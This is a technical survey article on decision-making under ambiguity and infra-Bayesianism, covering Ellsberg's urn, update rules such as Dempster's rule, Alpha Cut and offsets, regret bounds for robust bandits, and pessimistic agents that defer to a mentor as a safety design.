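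One of the new combinations makes "not yellow" certain and red certain given "not yellow", so bet IV cannot win. Its lower expectation therefore falls to 0 before any announcement, while that of bet III stays at 1/3. The agent now consistently prefers III, both before and after the announcement, but no longer has Ellsberg's preference for IV. The enlarged set also no longer reflects the one known fact about the urn, that exactly a third of the balls are red, because it lets the probability of red range from 1/9 to 1. The enlargement also depends on what the agent expects to hear, so an announcement about blue would require a different set.

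### Discarding distributions

Dempster's rule, the usual way to condition a belief function, moves the mass on each set of outcomes to the outcomes in that set that are still possible. When yellow is ruled out, the urn's mass of 2/3 on "blue or yellow" moves to blue. Bets III and IV are then worth 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent still prefers IV. But the rule does not always preserve preferences. Bets I and II are now also worth 1/3 and 2/3, so an agent that preferred I beforehand switches to II.

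Gilboa and Schmeidler show in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* that Dempster's rule agrees with maximum likelihood updating where both apply. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those on the evidence. For the urn, this leaves only the distribution with no yellow balls, which is a drastic conclusion to draw from one ball.

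There is a good reason to discard distributions. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and 66 of the first 99 tosses are heads. This record is 2³³ (more than eight billion) times as probable if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails. Halpern points out that conditioning each distribution still leaves both in the set, so the probability of heads on the next toss is still either 1/3 or 2/3. He considers this failure to learn perhaps the most serious weakness of the usual rule.

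A compromise, called Alpha Cut by its recent advocates, keeps a distribution only if the probability it gave the evidence is at least α times the highest that any distribution in the set gave. For any α well above 2⁻³³, the agent in Halpern's example discards the distribution for the coin that favours tails. But Alpha Cut ignores the payoff on yellow, so it cannot preserve both of Ellsberg's preferences. With α = 0.75, the lower probability after the announcement is 5/9 for blue and 1/3 for red, so the agent abandons bet I for bet II. With α below 1/2, it abandons bet IV for bet III instead.

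Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tested Alpha Cut in simulations where agents bet on coins of unknown bias, seeing four new tosses before each of 1,000 bets. Agents using Alpha Cut with α = 0.75 earned about as much as agents who conditioned every distribution. Both did worse than a Bayesian with a flat prior when the coin was strongly biased. The imprecise agents chose bets by a rule that gave the best case a weight of 3/4, rather than by maxmin. They also started with sets from which the usual rule can learn, so the simulations did not test Alpha Cut where it could help most, on sets from which the usual rule cannot learn.

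Peden and colleagues also describe an Alpha Cut agent that starts with every possible bias in its set and sees 200 heads in a row. Its range of probabilities for heads is 0.75 to 1 after the first toss and is the same after the last, because in their version the lowest probability for heads is always three-quarters of the highest. Halpern's version compares the probabilities that the biases give to the whole record, and 200 heads would eliminate every bias below about 0.9986, so this fault seems avoidable.

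Other proposals also let the evidence count against some distributions more than others. In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, Hill (2019) has the agent keep the conditional beliefs it is most confident in. The usual rule and maximum likelihood are special cases. In *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) replace the set with a score between 0 and 1 for how possible each hypothesis is. They multiply each score by the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescale so that the top score is 1. If both of Halpern's coins started at 1, the one that favours tails would end at 2⁻³³.

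### Keeping the value of the ruled-out branch

The remaining option, used in infra-Bayesianism, is to count the payoff on yellow. For bets III and IV, the agent restricts each distribution to red and blue without rescaling it, which leaves probabilities of 1/3 and t. It then adds 2/3 − t, the probability of yellow, because both bets would have paid 1 on yellow. Bet III is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − t = 1 − t, which is at least 1/3. Bet IV is worth t + 2/3 − t = 2/3. Both lower expectations are the same as before the announcement. Bets I and II pay nothing on yellow, so the agent adds nothing, and their lower expectations are also unchanged.

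| Update after "not yellow" | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Conditioning every distribution | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Alpha Cut, α = 0.75 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Infra-Bayesian, before rescaling | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The amount added is the offset. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the general rule as

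(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight and b is its offset. The value of a payoff f is then λ·E_μ[f] + b, and the lower expectation E(f) is the smallest such value in the set. A credal set is the case where every weight is 1 and every offset is 0. L equals 1 in the states that fit the evidence and 0 elsewhere, so μL is μ restricted to the states that fit. The payoff in the ruled-out states is g, and μ((1 − L)g) is their contribution to the expected value.

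The agent then normalises by subtracting E(0) from every offset and dividing all weights and offsets by E(1) − E(0), so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. This does not change how any options rank. Normalising is impossible if E(1) = E(0), much as a Bayesian cannot condition on an event of probability zero.

With a single distribution μ, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Write c for the offset μ((1 − L)g). The raw value of f is μ(Lf) + c, E(0) is c and E(1) is μ(L) + c, so the normalised value is

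(μ(Lf) + c − c) / (μ(L) + c − c) = μ(Lf) / μ(L),

the ordinary conditional expectation. The payoff in the ruled-out branch cancels, which is why a Bayesian can forget it. In a larger set c usually differs from one distribution to the next, and subtracting one number cannot cancel them all.

Much of this idea is older than infra-Bayesianism. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) describes a family of rules from Gilboa and Schmeidler. Under these rules, the agent prefers whichever of two bets it would have preferred before seeing the evidence if both paid some fixed h in the ruled-out branch. Dempster's rule sets h to the best possible prize, which is why it worked for bets III and IV, which pay the best prize on yellow, and failed for I and II. Infra-Bayesianism sets h to whatever the agent's plan would actually have paid, so updating preserves the earlier preference by construction.

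### Why credal sets are not enough

A credal set cannot store an offset. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa) gives an example showing that weights alone are not enough either. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails", under Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In the first, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

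Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Always naming the side correctly has an expected reward of 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so always saying "tails" is the better policy under maxmin. If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions both environments on this, each answer gets a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to stick to its plan. With offsets, the agent still counts what the tails branch contributed to the expected reward, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" then has a lower expectation of 0.25, and saying "tails" has one of 0.5. Both environments gave heads the same probability, so this difference comes only from the offsets.

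No credal set can reproduce this result. After normalisation, a ticket that pays x in COPY and y in REVERSE HEADS is worth the smaller of x + 1/2 and y. A ticket that pays 1 in REVERSE HEADS and nothing in COPY is therefore worth 1/2, and so is a ticket that pays half as much. Under any credal set, halving the payoffs halves the value, as Walley's second condition requires. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace credal sets with infradistributions, which are sets of weighted distributions with offsets, normalised as above.

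Hanany and Klibanoff achieve dynamic consistency without offsets by conditioning only some of the distributions, selected according to the choice the agent faces. Suppose the probability of blue ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. If the choice was between I and II, their agent keeps distributions that make red at least as likely as blue. If it was between III and IV, the agent keeps those that make blue at least as likely as red. Adding an option can change which distributions the agent may keep. An infradistribution depends on the payoff in the ruled-out branch but not on the list of options, which makes it easier to regard as a state of belief.

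With offsets, the agent also has no reason to avoid looking at White's coin. Suppose it plans to keep its 100-dollar ticket whichever side is up, and the coin shows "p". Before normalisation, keeping the ticket is worth 50x + 50(1 − x) = 50 dollars, where the second term is the offset from the "not p" branch. Taking the 40 dollars is worth 20 + 50(1 − x), which could be as low as 20, so the agent keeps the ticket as planned.

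The drawback is that the agent's preferences now depend on what it would have received in a branch that it knows did not happen. Suppose two people have the same beliefs about the urn, but one was promised 100 dollars if the ball was yellow. Both learn that it is not yellow, and each may now bet on red or blue for a prize of 100 dollars. Under the infra-Bayesian update, the one who was promised money for yellow bets on blue, and the other bets on red. Elga's complaint about Sally has more force here than in his own two-bet example, because the earlier bet there could still win or lose money, while the yellow prize is already lost.

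Hanany and Klibanoff, following Mark Machina, answer that an agent whose preferences do not separate across events should expect this. Bet IV was attractive because blue and yellow hedge each other, so an agent that ignores the yellow half after the draw loses its reason for choosing the bet. This argument is good for an agent that could have committed to a plan before the draw, but much weaker for one that first faces the choice after learning that the ball is not yellow and must invent a plan it never made to determine g.

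## How infra-Bayesian agents learn when no hypothesis is exactly true

An agent facing Ellsberg's urn can list every possible composition, so the true one is always among its hypotheses. Learning theorists use the term realizability for the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Under this assumption, by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, a Bayesian agent's predictions of what will happen under its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) converge to the true probabilities.

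An agent in the real world cannot count on realizability. It has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each one must be simpler than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and often other agents just as complex. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) calls this limit irreflexivity and points out that it also affects an agent that plans to modify itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a similar problem in games. Alice and Bob may each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. But a strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may be too complex to belong to it, so if Alice uses one, Bob's assumption about her is false.

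A reader of Gelb's post objected that an agent can sometimes identify a hypothesis it cannot compute. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can tell which function it is by asking about a network of n points that are all linked, because the answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply in the same discussion was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a learnable class containing an exact description of the universe. That judgement is not proven, but it is hard to dispute.

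Without realizability, a Bayesian loses the guarantee of convergence. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss, by Laplace's rule of succession. In Gelb's example, the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The agent's probability of heads is exactly 2/3 after every run of heads and close to 1/3 after every run of tails. It therefore favours the wrong side for about the first third of every run, however much data it has.

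A false assumption does not always do this much harm. If the coin alternated between heads and tails, the rule would settle at 1/2, which is the correct frequency even though it misses the pattern. But the agent cannot be sure which kind of error it is making.

### Laws that constrain only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism replaces complete descriptions of the world with partial ones. Each hypothesis is a crisp causal law, which assigns to every policy a credal set over complete histories of actions and observations. A Bayesian hypothesis is the special case where every set has a single member. A law is true if the actual distribution over histories lies in the set, so several laws can be true at once.

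Kosoy gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Suppose the world is an infinite sequence of bits, and one law requires every even-numbered bit to be zero. The law's credal set contains every distribution that makes this certain. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate.

The agent can spread a prior over many laws. If law i has weight wᵢ and assigns the credal set Λᵢ(π) to policy π, the value of the policy is

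V(π) = Σ wᵢ · min E_p[u], with each minimum taken over the distributions p in Λᵢ(π).

The agent therefore averages over laws, as a Bayesian would, and considers the worst case only within each law. As evidence comes in, it can learn which laws hold and exploit them.

Filan asked why the agent should not also average over the distributions inside each set, which would turn every law back into an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. Kosoy answered that any such average would commit the agent to definite predictions about the odd bits, for which it has no basis. Using an average that the agent can compute also assumes that the world is simple enough to compute, which Kosoy calls "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

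The average fails on any sequence in which each odd bit takes whichever value the average made less likely, given the earlier bits, or either value if there was a tie. However much evidence the agent sees, it never gives the actual value of the next odd bit a probability above 1/2. The average therefore gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero, even though the credal set allows for it. This does not matter if the agent's reward is independent of the odd bits, but the agent can lose heavily if it bets on them.

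### The bet against Omega

Gelb illustrates the drawback with a predictor called Omega. Two yes-or-no questions have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. Omega asks one question, and its opponent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows both answers and can predict how its opponent would bet on each question.

Bob is a Bayesian with a joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. Whatever that distribution is, one answer to the question he hears has a probability of at least 1/2. Betting on it has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars, so Bob always bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His average return is therefore 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round.

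Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every joint distribution Bob could have chosen. Under one of these distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever such a question exists, so her lower expectation if she plans to bet yes on both questions is −0.475 dollars. Every other plan that involves betting also has a negative lower expectation, so she declines and gets zero.

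The example depends on Bob's assumption that the answer to the question he hears is unrelated to how he bets. His bet does not change the answers, but Omega chooses the question based on how he would bet. A Bayesian with the hypothesis "Omega asks questions that I will get wrong" would decline too. Gelb regards this as an odd causal structure to believe in, but it is correct for anyone who knows what Omega can do. The example therefore shows that lacking the right hypothesis can hurt an agent, and that a wide credal set can protect such an agent.

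Omega must also be able to predict any coin its opponent tosses. If Bob or Ingrid could answer at random in a way Omega could not foresee, either would be right half the time and gain 5 cents a round on average.

### What counts as learning

Ingrid stays safe by declining, but a learning agent should also learn to do well. Learning theorists often study this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees the outcome. In a robust bandit, which Kosoy originally called an imprecise bandit, each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) of outcome distributions to each arm x. One hypothesis h* is true, but the agent does not know which. In each round, the agent picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution from h*(x), and the agent sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives a reward r(x, y).

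The guaranteed value of an arm is its lower expectation under the true law, and V* is the highest guaranteed value of any arm. Regret over T rounds is

R_T = T·V* − E[total reward].

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches or exceeds V*, the best reward an agent could guarantee if it knew the law. This benchmark is weaker than the usual one, the best reward available in the true environment.

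An experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows how much weaker an infra-Bayesian regret guarantee can be than an ordinary one. One arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm because its minimum probability is higher. If the first arm always pays out with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4, the agent misses an average of 0.3 payouts per round forever, but it still has no regret by the infra-Bayesian definition.

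A richer class of laws can fix this. Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that a learner with low regret under every law in its class must do about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees. If the class also included the law "the first arm pays out at least 65 per cent of the time", and that law were true, the learner would have to earn at least about 0.65 a round. How well an infra-Bayesian agent does in a favourable environment therefore depends on which regularities its laws can express.

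The weaker benchmark also makes some otherwise unlearnable problems learnable. The usual alternative, agnostic learning, makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in some class. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. Measuring regret against V* avoids this exponential growth.

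### From regret bounds to algorithms

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved that for a large class of linear problems, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is about ten times as large, and the bound on average regret per round is about a tenth as large.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day to reduce waiting. Residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but how these divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The law constrains only the total, so the learner has to discover it and prepare for the worst split. Standard methods do not fit this problem, because the split follows no fixed distribution and a small change to the lights might abruptly change where people drive.

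Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems, including those with many steps per episode. They characterise the problems in which regret can be kept to T raised to a power below 1. Their learning method works like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor, which profits if the law is true and the market's forecasts fall far outside the law's credal set. The bettors' total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the forecasts must end up close to the credal set of every true law, though they need not match the true distribution. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards, which keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic. For multi-step problems, the method improved the best known growth of regret from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2), ignoring logarithms, but it is not computationally efficient.

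In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first of these learners that runs in polynomial time, for a case where arms and outcomes are points in balls and linear equations relate each arm to its possible average outcomes. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case in that region and enlarges the region when results fall too far outside it. The region starts small, so the learner is at first optimistic about which law is true, though it still assumes the worst about whatever each law leaves open. The number of enlargements grows only logarithmically with T, and regret again grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had reached regret of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T.

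Slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves them unless P = NP. These include cases where the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, or where the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the law is known. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case where that is easy but learning the law is still hard. These results matter because the argument for infra-Bayesianism starts from the agent's limited computing power, and a learner that needs unlimited computation to handle partial laws does not solve that problem.

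### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues also built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, announced in May 2026. In their main learning test, the agent chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a safe world, these are the only possible rewards. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky and an ordinary prior over which arm is which. The Bayesian agent has a prior over both. In the table, regret is the loss compared with the best policy for the true world.

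| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. The arms differ by 0.4 in reward per pull, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times.

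The Bayesian's prior also had to be quite wrong to cause these losses. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trap had about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that rate, a Bayesian that knows which arm gives rewards more often should avoid that arm if it assigns a risky world a probability above about 4 per cent. More importantly, the Bayesian's hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds, so the experiment tests the effect of a wrong prior rather than non-realizability, the problem that infra-Bayesianism was designed to solve.

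### Pessimism with a mentor

The regret bounds above allow the learner to try arms and find out what they do. In a robust bandit, a bad arm affects only one round, and the same arms are available in the next. An advanced AI, however, could make a mistake that leaves it unable to try again.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a maxmin agent designed for this situation. The agent selects world models in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, for example 95 per cent. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models. A higher β includes less likely models and makes the agent more cautious.

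Such an agent would rarely explore, so it has a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

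Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class, the designers can set β so that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it, even if the designers don't know how to describe the event. A model in which an unprecedented event is catastrophic fits the past as well as one in which the event is harmless, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the first model in its set.

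These results assume realizability, which means that the agent's class of models must contain the true environment. The class can include every computable environment, but then no real agent could do the calculations. The agent's pessimism also differs from an infra-Bayesian's. As Cohen and Hutter's agent learns, all the models in its set come to predict the consequences of its own policy accurately, whereas an infra-Bayesian that has learned the true law remains uncertain about whatever the law leaves open.

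In a forum post with the same title, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. A newer design makes an agent cautious without a maxmin rule. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give a Bayesian agent hypotheses under which rewards can be hugely negative, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that could plausibly end in disaster. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted reward drops below a threshold.

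### Is maxmin too cautious for advanced AI?

Critics argue that an AI with a wide credal set would conclude that any action might lead to catastrophe, and so do nothing useful. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen accepts that pessimistic agents face this danger and proposes adding training data to show that some courses of action have turned out fine. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent does not assume the worst about everything, because it has a prior over laws, and some laws limit how likely a disaster is. If the evidence supports those laws, the agent plans accordingly.

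Whether this reply works depends on how the agent's beliefs represent the catastrophe. Suppose an action is worth 1 under a well-supported law but could lose 1,000 under another law that permits anything, while doing nothing is worth 0 under both. If the permissive law has weight w, the action is worth (1 − w) − 1,000w, so the agent acts only if w is below about one in a thousand. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty between the two laws, it never acts. If the laws are weighted but doing nothing could also lose 1,000 under the permissive law, the possible loss is the same either way, so the agent acts for any w below 1.

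So the agent need not be paralysed, but somebody has to decide whether a catastrophe belongs inside a credal set or in a separate law with a precise weight. In the second case, the agent's behaviour can depend on whether that weight is 0.0005 or 0.002, a distinction the evidence may not support. Kosoy suggests starting from a prior that favours simple hypotheses and replacing each one with a coarser law that the agent can handle. The regret bounds require no choice of weights because they hold for every law in the class, but they rely on the agent finding out which law is true, which in the trap bandit can mean springing the trap.

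Another criticism is that laws would have to be infeasibly detailed to guarantee anything worthwhile. Kosoy replies that the world only needs to have some simple properties that take little computation to use, and that the agent can exploit those and leave the rest unspecified. The traffic example supports this, because a constraint on the total number of trips is enough to set the lights sensibly.

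A household robot, one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, is harder. They propose describing the robot's movements and the objects around it with ordinary probabilities, and the people with a set of distributions. If that set allows the people to do anything, they might undo all the robot's work, so the best reward the robot can guarantee is no higher than if it stayed switched off. A robot that never moved would then have no regret. The robot can guarantee a clean kitchen only if the law excludes most of the ways people could interfere, so the law must contain a fair amount of knowledge about people. This is much less than a complete model of them, but nobody has yet shown that an agent can learn such laws in an open-ended world with a realistic amount of computation.
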